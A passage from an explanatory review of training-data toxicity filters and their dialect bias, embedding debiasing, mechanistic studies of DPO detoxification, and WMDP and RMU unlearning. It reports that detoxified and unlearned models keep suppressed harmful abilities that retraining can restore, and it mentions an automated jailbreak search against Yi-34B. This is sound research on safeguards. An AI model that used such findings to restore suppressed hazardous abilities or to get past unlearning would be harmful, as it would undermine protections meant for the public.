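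The word list's bias against African-American English is real, but its exact size is less certain than the figure of 42% suggests. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, had native speakers read C4 texts that the same classifier had labelled as African-American English. They found features of the dialect in fewer than half, and in only 23% of the texts about which the classifier was most confident. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. But they also used a separate tool to look for 17 grammatical features of the dialect, such as the missing "is", and found that the word list had made all of them rarer.

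This also affects Welbl and colleagues' comparison, because even their undetoxified model had never seen the pages that the list removed.

### Bad labels and shared subject matter

Harmful and harmless text can become entangled because the labels are wrong. When Sap and colleagues tested Perspective, it gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%. The two sentences mean much the same in African-American English. A rater who knows the dialect would mark both as harmless, and a classifier trained on enough such examples could learn to tell harmless uses from harmful ones. Adding harmless examples that contain words like "Muslim" should likewise weaken the link between those words and toxicity.

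Some evidence suggests that this works. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) discusses an earlier test of four hate speech classifiers. All four handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs. The paper's explanation is that training data contains plenty of friendly swearing but few slurs used in solidarity.

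In other cases, the entanglement is in the subject matter itself, and better labels cannot remove it. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of a message to a 13-year-old, "don't tell your mum about our chats". The message may be part of grooming if it comes from an unknown adult, but it is harmless if it comes from an older sibling who is planning a surprise present. No label attached to the text alone can be right in both cases.

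The problem also arises with unambiguous text. A model that can explain why a slur hurts, summarize a hate crime trial or write a convincing bigot in a novel has to know language that it could also use for abuse. Even with correct labels, removing everything that resembles abusive text would also remove part of these abilities. Hazardous biology overlaps with ordinary biology in much the same way, so this overlap is the more worrying precedent for unlearning.

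*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight moderation systems based on language models on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether the slur in each post was reclaimed or derogatory. The systems' agreement with the majority judgement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance. Agreement was lowest for the n-word, where nearly every system did worse than chance.

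Better instructions helped some of the systems, but not always by making them better at distinguishing reclaimed from derogatory language. When the researchers told ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, that reclaimed language was allowed, its F1 score for recognizing such language rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but it also became more lenient towards derogatory posts. Definitions made two other models less accurate. Some of these errors can surely be fixed, since the human judges read the same posts. But the judges were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a system often cannot infer from a post.

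Better labels also require deciding whose judgement counts. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which raters with more racist beliefs were more likely to call African-American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. Choosing raters from the community helps but does not guarantee agreement. Deas and colleagues' three native speakers agreed well on whether a text sounded native, but no better than chance on whether it reinforced stereotypes.

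### Proposed remedies and current filters

Xu and colleagues propose improving the toxicity datasets, either by changing the instructions to raters, as Sap and colleagues did, or by replacing the simple toxic label with a more detailed scheme. Both changes can make labelling more expensive. Another option is to keep the biased data and use training methods that resist false correlations, but the researchers say even the best of these methods were far from perfect. These proposals address bad labels and skewed samples, but they don't address shared subject matter.

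*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found few attempts to correct the known bias. One exception was the team behind the Dolma corpus, which checked its toxicity classifier on several dialects. Many recent reports describe their filters vaguely or not at all, so outsiders have to test publicly available filters instead.

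Those tests still show the bias. Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of web texts in the two dialects, and 13 were more likely to remove the African-American English texts. However, they had used the unreliable dialect classifier to select the texts, and most of the filters were less likely to remove transcripts of real conversations in the dialect than tweets or hip hop lyrics. Some of the apparent bias against the dialect may therefore be a bias against informal writing and songs.

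Replacing Perspective does not solve the problem either. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, the original model in the Detoxify package, and found that on average it scored African-American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services and found that they flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies that challenge hate speech. In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only half of the 400 were hateful and the rest were harmless.

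The bias against mentions of minorities also persists. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) compared four filters for training data with three models that screen chatbots' inputs and outputs. The C4 word list and all three screening models flagged sentences about transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences about cisgender people. Two student annotators would have kept about 90% of the flagged text they read, but the researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

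None of these studies repeats Xu and colleagues' comparison of a model before and after detoxification. The closest evidence comes from reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training so that it learns to give the answers people prefer. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models matched human preferences less well for text in African-American English. The models also scored replies in White-aligned English higher, even when the prompt was in African-American English. Higher scores for such replies can be harmless or even welcome, since Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African-American users preferred chatbots that did not write in the dialect, but those users still need a chatbot to understand it.

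More capable classifiers may reduce the problem, but more in some languages than in others. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, from a keyword list to two current moderation models, on harmful and harmless texts with similar wording in 11 languages. The more capable systems were better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones in nine of the languages, but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet.

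## What debiasing and detoxification left inside the model

A toxicity score alone does not show whether a method removed toxicity from a model or only suppressed it. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed the same problem with gender bias in word embeddings, where two methods that seemed to remove the bias had mostly hidden it.

### Removing a gender direction

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that works like a position in space. A program sets the numbers according to which words occur together in a large body of text, so words with similar meanings end up close together. Differences between vectors also carry meaning. For example, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) found that in an embedding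 trained on Google News, the step from "man" to "woman" was also roughly the same as the step from "computer programmer" to "homemaker".

They compared ten pairs such as "she" and "he" and found that a single direction accounted for most of the differences within the pairs. They measured a word's gender bias by its projection on this direction, which is how far its vector extends along it. If g is a vector of length 1 in the gender direction, their method replaces the vector w of each word that should be neutral with

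w − (w · g) g

and rescales the result to length 1. The term w · g is the projection, so the new vector has none. A second step puts both members of each gendered pair at the same distance from every neutral word, so that "babysit" is as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother".

By this measure the method works perfectly, but it hardly changes the similarity between most neutral words. The similarity of two words is the dot product of their vectors, and the gender direction contributes the product of their projections onto it. For occupations, the average size of the projection was 0.08. If two words both have that projection, the gender direction adds 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064, to their similarity, on a scale where identical words score 1.

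The effect is larger for some strongly gendered words. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender. They called such links between neutral words indirect bias and wanted to reduce it, but did not measure how much remained across the vocabulary after debiasing.

### What the neighbours revealed

Gonen and Goldberg did measure it. They left out words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", and took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased of the rest, as measured in the original embedding. In one test, an algorithm sorted these words into two clusters by position alone. In another, they trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words to predict the original bias of 4,000 others. Guessing would be right about half the time in both tests.

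They also counted how many of a word's nearest neighbours had been male-biased before debiasing. After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to male ones, but it was still close to words stereotyped as female, such as "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

They repeated the tests on a second method, by Zhao and colleagues. It trains a new embedding that puts most gender information in one number, then drops that number.

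| Test | Gender direction removed: before → after | Gender number dropped: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match original bias | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |
| Correlation of neighbours with original bias | 0.74 → 0.69 | 0.77 → 0.74 |
| The same, for professions only | 0.75 → 0.61 | 0.82 → 0.79 |

Some of what these tests recovered is probably subject matter rather than prejudice. The most female-biased words included "bra" and "diets", and the most male-biased included "teammates" and "knee surgery". An algorithm could sort many of these words into clothing and sport without any information about gender. A method that reduced the clustering result to chance might therefore also destroy useful distinctions.

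But a program that screens job applications could discriminate through these associations even if it never saw the words "he" and "she", which was Gonen and Goldberg's main concern. They argue that the gender direction can be used to measure bias but does not determine it. Both methods had reduced the same number that their developers used to check for success, much as later detoxification methods reduced the Perspective score.

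### Debiasing that removed more

A year earlier, Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, had found that removal can be real but incomplete. They trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while a second classifier tried to infer the author's race from the network's internal vectors. (The race labels were estimated from the author's location and choice of words.) They also trained the network to make this classifier fail, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 49%, about chance.

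Elazar and Goldberg then trained a new classifier of the same design on the finished network's vectors, and it reached 56% accuracy. The same kind of classifier reached 64.5% on a network trained without the attempt at removal. So the training had removed some of the information, but less than the first classifier's failure suggested.

A probe is a classifier that tests what information a model's internal vectors contain. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the vector by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. Because a linear probe can compute so little by itself, its success means that the information is easily accessible in the vectors, though the model may not use it. If a linear probe fails, a more complex one might still succeed.

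Later methods passed stricter tests. *LEACE* (2023) removed gender from BERT's final vectors, so that linear probes could predict it no better than chance. A profession classifier's accuracy gaps between men and women still correlated with the share of women in each profession, though the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.39. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) almost fully erased gender from word embeddings, even when tested with nonlinear probes, but gender became harder to recover only as the method kept fewer of the embeddings' dimensions.

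A model's behavior and the information a probe can find in it may also change independently. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, to predict people's occupations from their biographies. For each occupation, they measured the gap between how often the model was right about women and how often it was right about men. This gap had a correlation of 0.76 with the share of women in the occupation.

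Balancing the training data, by discarding biographies until each occupation had as many women as men, lowered the correlation to 0.32. The researchers then froze the rest of the model and retrained only its last layer, which turns the internal vector into a prediction, on the original data. The correlation rose to 0.70, so most of the bias had still been available inside the model.

Deleting names and gendered words from the biographies had nearly the opposite effect, reducing the gender information a probe could extract by more than half but lowering the correlation only to 0.70. So not all debiasing was superficial, but the method with the best outward result left much of the bias in place. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) even found that pushing models towards unbiased predictions made the bias easier for a probe to extract. That work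 concerned misleading shortcuts in datasets, not social prejudice.

### Inside a detoxified GPT-2

Comparable evidence about toxicity came only in 2024, the year Li and colleagues published WMDP. It helps explain the earlier detoxification results but came too late to count as a warning from that period. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined GPT-2 medium before and after detoxifying it.

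They first trained a linear probe on about 560,000 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe took the model's last-layer vector, averaged over the words of a comment, and classified 94% of unseen comments correctly. The probe's weights form a vector that points in the direction that best separates toxic from non-toxic text.

Lee and colleagues used this direction to find the parts of the model that promote toxic words. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, which successively update an internal vector x. Part of each layer consists of 4,096 pairs of vectors, a key k and a value v, and adds the following sum to x:

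m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆, where each m = f(k · x)

The function f keeps large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes most negative ones close to zero. A value vector therefore has a strong effect only when x resembles its key. Each value vector makes some words more likely and others less likely. Lee and colleagues selected the 128 value vectors whose directions were closest to the probe's. Several promoted obscenities, and one promoted words like "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

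To check that these vectors affect the output, the researchers subtracted one of them from x in the last layer as the model generated text. Average toxicity on 1,199 especially provocative prompts from RealToxicityPrompts fell from 0.453 to 0.305. Subtracting the probe's vector instead lowered it to 0.245.

They then detoxified the model with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, this avoids the need to train a separate reward model first. The loss for each pair is

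−log sigmoid(β (log P − log N))

P is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the preferred continuation, divided by the probability that the original model assigns to it. N is the same ratio for the rejected continuation. The sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that scales the difference.

At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training halves the probability of the rejected text and leaves that of the preferred text unchanged, the loss falls to 0.41 when β is 1. The loss depends only on how likely the two texts are, so a model can reduce the loss without losing the ability to write the rejected text.

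Lee and colleagues created 24,576 pairs of continuations for Wikipedia sentences. The preferred continuation in each pair was GPT-2's ordinary output. They generated the rejected one with PPLM, the steering method from earlier detoxification work, which they used in reverse to make the text more toxic. Training stopped improving the model after only about 6,000 pairs.

Average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. Yet the weights barely changed. Every parameter, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction.

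Detoxification had changed how strongly the model activated the toxic vectors. Tiny adjustments across many earlier layers together moved x away from the vectors' keys. Toxic words also remained among the model's predictions. After "You are such a piece of", the original model's most likely next word was an obscenity. The detoxified model's was "work", but the obscenity still ranked third.

The small change in the weights is weak evidence that the capacity for toxic behaviour remained in the model, since an equally small change was enough to halve the toxicity. There is better evidence in that the toxic vectors still worked when activated, and Lee and colleagues restored the toxic behaviour.

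However, their explanation of how DPO reduces toxicity was incomplete. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, studied GPT-2 medium and three newer models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic vectors to their levels after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model.

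Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the vectors in these layers. After DPO, slightly more than half of them pushed less towards toxicity and the rest pushed more, with a net reduction. Again the value vectors had hardly changed, and Yang and colleagues describe the harmful abilities as "thinly masked". Adjusting activations directly could match or beat DPO's toxicity scores without changing any weights, although the output usually matched Wikipedia text somewhat less well. A model can therefore get a good toxicity score without losing any of its harmful abilities.

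### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Much fine-tuning may work in a similar way. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small models on artificial tasks, such as counting how often the letter "a" occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned the models to count "b" instead, sometimes on strings that always contained exactly one more "b" than "a". A model can solve this task by counting "a" as before and adding one. The researchers call this kind of small addition to an existing ability a wrapper. The fine-tuned model seems to have lost the ability to count "a", but a linear probe could often still recover the correct count from its activations.

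They also tested models that write short children's stories. After pretraining on stories that included plot twists, they fine-tuned the models not to write twists, and then trained them on twists again. For comparison, they gave the same training to a model pretrained on stories without twists. In one version of the experiment, both models began with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 training steps, the share was 56% for the model pretrained on twists and 31% for the other. After 3,000 steps, the other model had caught up.

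As in any relearning test, only the faster return is evidence that the ability had survived. But the percentages are noisy, and in several versions fine-tuning had not eliminated most of the twists. The models were also tiny, and fine-tuning with larger steps sometimes changed the underlying ability more.

Jain and colleagues found that wrappers were usually confined to a few components, often in the later layers, whereas DPO's changes were spread throughout the model. Lee and colleagues suspect the difference comes from DPO's built-in pressure to stay close to the original model. Both groups agree that the old ability survives, but they differ on where the change takes place.

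### How far the evidence extends

Lee and colleagues studied one small model and one training method, DPO. Yang and colleagues added larger models but also studied DPO, so these experiments do not show that all detoxification is suppression. Welbl and colleagues' training filter produced new models that had learned nothing from the removed pages that could be suppressed. The wrapper account is more plausible for Gehman and colleagues' fine-tuning on non-toxic text, which started from a finished model, but the DPO experiments did not test that method.

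*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* compares methods more directly. Its own method, REPO, trains a small classifier to distinguish toxic from non-toxic continuations using the model's internal vectors, and trains the model to make the classifier fail. A penalty keeps the model's predictions on non-toxic text close to the original. This resembles the training that Elazar and Goldberg warned about, so the classifier's failure alone would prove little. The researchers therefore also retrained the detoxified models briefly on toxic text.

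DPO cut GPT-2 medium's toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.513 to 0.224, but retraining raised it to 0.357, reversing about 46% of the reduction. With REPO, retraining raised toxicity from 0.206 to 0.294, reversing about 29%. On the larger Gemma-2B, retraining reversed about 25% of the reduction with DPO and about 15% with REPO. So some methods leave less toxic behavior in the model than others, or at least make it harder to bring back.

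But the experiment had no comparison model that had never learned toxic language, so it cannot distinguish recovery from new learning. New learning must have played some part, because retraining after RMU, the method designed to unlearn hazardous knowledge, raised Gemma-2B's toxicity to 0.579, above the 0.486 it had before any detoxification.

Suppressing toxic text may be enough for ordinary users, who see only the model's output. Developers who adapt the model to a new task have more reason to worry, because Jain and colleagues warn that even unrelated fine-tuning could accidentally remove a wrapper. The evidence is mixed. When the REPO researchers retrained the DPO models on harmless text, GPT-2 medium's toxicity barely rose, from 0.224 to 0.237, but Gemma-2B's rose from 0.244 to 0.304, as much as it did after retraining on toxic text.

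## WMDP and RMU: unlearning measured by multiple-choice questions

Until 2024, researchers who wanted to remove hazardous knowledge from a model had no public test of whether they had succeeded. AI companies and governments tested models for such knowledge, but mostly in private, by hand and for a few specific scenarios. Li and colleagues created the WMDP benchmark to fill this gap. It has 3,668 four-option questions (1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry) and cost more than $200,000 to develop.

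### Questions close to the hazard

A public list of questions about how to make a biological weapon, with the right answers marked, would help attackers, so a benchmark can't safely test that knowledge directly. Li and colleagues therefore distinguished three levels of knowledge. General biology, such as what mitochondria do, is harmless, and a model should keep it. The most dangerous level includes instructions for making smallpox. WMDP covers the expert knowledge in between, such as reverse genetics, the techniques for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Li and colleagues assumed that a model that loses this middle level will also lose much of the most dangerous level.

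Many of the biology questions cover precursors of the hazard. Someone who wanted to design a new virus, for example, would probably first need to know the published research on making existing viruses more transmissible. Chemistry topics mix harmless and very sensitive facts, so the chemistry questions come from near the boundary between the two. The computer security questions cover components of an attack, such as the mechanism that triggers malicious code, with an emphasis on components that have mainly offensive uses.

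The academics and technical consultants who wrote the questions first set out the steps an attacker would have to take. In biology, these run from the idea through design, building and testing to release. The writers then drafted questions that might come up during those steps. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question for quality. Two further specialists reviewed each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information, and lawyers helped check the whole set against US export controls. Li and colleagues judged 122 biology questions too sensitive to release and kept them as a private test.

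The middle level also has many legitimate uses. 228 of the biology questions are about viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genes into cells. One is about which vector works in both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapy researcher needs to know. Li and colleagues acknowledge the medical benefits but judge that wide public access to this knowledge has little value and could do harm. They may be right, but even a method that removed exactly what WMDP tests and nothing else would remove legitimate science.

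The overlap also means that a model might reconstruct a dangerous procedure from the harmless knowledge it keeps, as Barez and colleagues warn. The same forget set can therefore remove knowledge a virologist needs and still leave enough for an attacker to use.

### The forget and retain sets

Li and colleagues released forget and retain sets along with the questions. The biology forget set has 24,453 papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, including the papers used to write the questions. The retain set has 66,360 papers on general biology, chosen to avoid the questions' topics.

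For computer security, Li and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for hacking-related terms. They had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive cybersecurity content and kept those that scored at least 9. They built the retain set from searches for ordinary subjects such as databases and operating systems. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to general ability.

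RMU never trains on the WMDP questions, because they are meant to test whether training on a sample removes a whole field of knowledge. But the test is not fully independent of the training, because the biology forget set includes the papers that the experts used to write the questions. RMU might work less well on hazardous facts from other papers.

Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for unlearning instead of their own retain sets. The method worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set, since training on similar text could reteach the model what it had just lost. This choice greatly affected what else the model lost.

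### How RMU works

RMU changes a model's activations, the internal vectors that each layer passes to the next. It trains the model to produce useless activations at one fairly early layer for hazardous text, while keeping the activations for other text unchanged.

Let h_new(t) be the activations for token t in the model during training, and h_old(t) the activations for the same token in a frozen copy of the original. The two parts of the loss are

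forget loss = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over retain-set tokens of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖²

and RMU minimizes

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The double bars with the exponent stand for the squared distance between two vectors, which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The vector u has a random direction that stays fixed throughout training. Its entries are drawn at random between 0 and 1, then scaled so that u has length 1. The number c sets the length of the target c·u, and α is the weight of the retain loss.

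For example, suppose activations have only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A hazardous sentence starts at (1, 0) and a Wikipedia sentence at (0, 1). The forget loss is 5² + 8² = 89. The retain loss is 0 because training hasn't changed the activations yet.

Suppose one training update moves the hazardous sentence to (4, 5), which reduces the forget loss to 2² + 3² = 13. The update also shifts the Wikipedia sentence slightly, to (0.1, 1.2), for a retain loss of 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. If α is 1,200, the total loss is 13 + 60 = 73, down from 89. If the update had shifted the Wikipedia sentence to (0.2, 1.3) instead, the retain loss would have been 0.13 and the total 169, much higher than 89. A large α therefore favours updates that scramble the representations of hazardous text and barely change those of Wikipedia text.

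Training could eventually bring both losses to zero, with the hazardous sentence at (6, 8) and the Wikipedia sentence still at (0, 1). But a sentence from a virology textbook might have started at (0.8, 0.6), a mixture of the two. If the layer treats mixtures proportionally, that sentence ends up at 0.8 × (6, 8) + 0.6 × (0, 1), which is (4.8, 7). Its activations are then more than eight times their original length and nearly as scrambled as those of the hazardous sentence. Real layers are not this simple, but the problem is general, because neither loss measures what happens to text that is in neither set.

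The direction of u hardly matters. Li and colleagues' first version of the method pushed activations towards those of a novice in the subject, but further tests showed that the benefit came from making the activations larger. Later layers apparently cannot process inputs so far outside their normal range.

The right settings vary between models. For Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, Li and colleagues used the seventh layer, a c of 6.5 and an α of 1,200. For two larger models, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, c was 300. For all three models, they changed weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it, and tried no more than 500 updates.

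This need for tuning may explain why RMU has not worked equally well on every model. Atil and colleagues tested it on four models, using a score that combines lost hazardous knowledge with retained general knowledge. RMU raised the score of Mistral-7B, the model Zephyr was built from, from 0.28 to 0.40, but barely changed the scores of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Olmo 3.

### What the models lost

The main measure of general ability was MMLU, whose questions cover 57 subjects, from law to physics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. Random guessing would score 25%.

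| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP computer security | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

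The results in the first three rows were clearly better than those of earlier methods. Li and colleagues also applied the gradient ascent method from *Large Language Model Unlearning* to Zephyr. It lowered the WMDP biology score only to 59.5%, but it lowered the MMLU score to 44.7% and left the model unable to hold a conversation. Two other methods lowered WMDP scores further, but they also lowered MMLU by 7 and 17 points. Both came from work on image classification, so they may not have been strong baselines.

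The last two rows are much less encouraging. Zephyr's virology score fell to the level of guessing, and its computer security score fell by 20 points. The MMLU average hides these losses because it covers so many unrelated subjects. If all 57 counted equally, together they would lower it by only 0.8 points.

Accounting for guessing makes the damage look even worse. Before RMU, Zephyr scored 38.7 points above chance on WMDP biology and 27.4 on MMLU virology. RMU removed 84% of the first margin and 97% of the second. By this rough measure, Zephyr lost a larger share of its introductory virology than of the expert knowledge that RMU was meant to remove. Mixtral fared better, losing 82% of its margin on WMDP biology and 63% on virology.

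Li and colleagues report this damage and trace it to the retain set. Wikitext contains little virology, so the training can't separate the hazardous part of the subject from the rest. They encourage other researchers to use the retain sets on biology and computing, and *TULIP* (2026), which introduces a newer unlearning method, does so. It notes that this test is harder because the model must keep knowledge closely related to what it loses, while a general retain set may favour general exams such as MMLU. The easier arrangement is still common. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) uses Wikitext as the retain set, measures utility with MMLU and compares its method with RMU on Zephyr.

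The choice of forget set also matters. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* studies models that must stop reproducing particular songs and books. When the researchers chose the forget set with the evaluation in mind, the model almost completely stopped reproducing the passages it was meant to forget, but it also got worse on other material. Copying a song word for word is a different problem from knowing virology, but the result is a reason for caution about a biology forget set that includes the sources of the test questions.

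Testing hazardous and harmless knowledge separately can also miss damage that appears when a prompt contains both. *BLUR* (2025) describes inserting forget-set text into MMLU questions. This lowered RMU's performance, while other unlearning methods, tested on other forget sets, mostly maintained theirs. The result fits how RMU works, since it scrambles the activations for the inserted words, and later layers have to use those activations to answer the rest of the question. A doctor who pasted a paragraph about a dangerous virus into an otherwise ordinary request might get a worse answer for the same reason.

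Li and colleagues propose giving different users different models when defenders need the knowledge as much as attackers do. A company could offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved virologists and security professionals. This would limit what legitimate users lose to unlearning, but the company would have to verify who its customers are and what they intend. The approach also cannot work for models whose weights anyone can download, since the original would have to stay private.

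### Answers without knowledge

The standard procedure for WMDP compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and counts the most probable one as its answer, so the model does not have to write anything. This is quick and prevents disputes about grading, but it also means that a model can get credit even if it lacks the knowledge being tested.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. Experts who write such questions probably tend to make the correct answer more careful and complete than the wrong ones. O'Brien and colleagues then gave three large models the four options without the question. The models scored 55%, 51% and 50%, about twice the score expected from guessing. All three were right on the same 405 questions. If they had guessed independently, all three would have been right on only about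 20.

O'Brien and colleagues built two stricter tests. The first drops those 405 questions and keeps the remaining 868. The second presents each option separately, as a continuation of the question. The option to which the model assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length, counts as its answer. This test has 1,076 questions because it excludes 197 that make no sense without a list of options, such as those with "all of the above" as an option.

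Scores on both are much lower, as these percentages show.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 guessable questions | The other 868 | The 1,076, options not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 63.9 | 85.7 | 53.7 | 38.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 69.6 | 87.2 | 61.4 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 89.1 | 64.6 | 46.3 |

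Shortcuts may not explain the whole difference. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) argues that a model can sometimes answer by legitimate means without seeing the question. For example, if only one of four statements about a viral enzyme is true, a model that knows virology can identify it from the options alone. Removing questions that three strong models got right also makes the remaining set harder, regardless of why they got them right.

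O'Brien and colleagues' own results support this. On the 405 guessable questions, the two models they trained on filtered data scored 49% and 57%, while the model trained on unfiltered data scored 73%. On the other 868, the gap was only about 9 points. The guessable questions seem to test both knowledge and exam technique, because filtering out biology papers should not have lowered scores on them so much if they tested only technique.

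The shortcuts also change the meaning of RMU's best result. Zephyr's score of 31% is close to the 25% expected from guessing, but below the 46% that someone who knew no biology would get by always choosing the longest answer. It is also below the 40% and 41% that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which had read little hazardous biology, scored on the full set. RMU therefore seems to have removed the model's ability to exploit the wording of the options, as well as its knowledge. This suggests that RMU disrupts the processing of any question on the subject.

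Other observations fit this explanation. Li and colleagues tried to jailbreak Yi-34B with an automated search for a string of characters that would make it answer hazardous questions. The search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps on the original model, but on the unlearned model it had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. They took this as a sign of robustness, though they tested only one question each from biology and computer security. Linear probes also did little better than chance at recovering the right answers from the unlearned models' activations.

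But we would expect scrambled activations to produce gibberish whether or not the facts remain in the weights. Li and colleagues themselves wrote that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it, and they found that further training on the forget set restored the computer security score.

This weakens one of the arguments for WMDP. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, whereas a model with a high score may still be unable to use its knowledge. The first claim is plausible for an unmodified model, which would normally give the answers if it knew them. It is less convincing for a model trained specifically to lose its ability to answer such questions.

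Multiple-choice scores can also fail to show how a model behaves when it writes full answers. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve unlearning methods and found that these scores often overstated their success. MMLU did not fully reveal the general damage from methods that drive the model's predictions away from the original's. Multiple-choice questions also poorly measured methods that teach a model to decline hazardous questions, because the model must rank four letters even if it would decline to answer in conversation. The paper recommends adding questions that require written answers, both for the knowledge a model should lose and for the knowledge it should keep.

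### From right answers to laboratory work

Knowing every fact in WMDP would give an attacker only part of what they need. Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as keeping cells free of contamination or seeing whether they are healthy. The best evidence on whether a model's knowledge helps people with such work is a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

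They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025. All participants could use the internet. Half, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use.

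Together, the tasks modelled reverse genetics, one of the subjects in WMDP. The three central tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing an adeno-associated virus, a type used in gene therapy. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

Of the 77 participants with access to AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet, a difference well within chance. The AI group succeeded more often at cell culture (69% against 55%), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant (80% against 63%).

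The trial leaves open the possibility that AI helped. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The AI group also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more participants completed the step in the AI group than in the internet group. So modest help is the most likely reading, and very large help is unlikely, at least for novices using models of that period.

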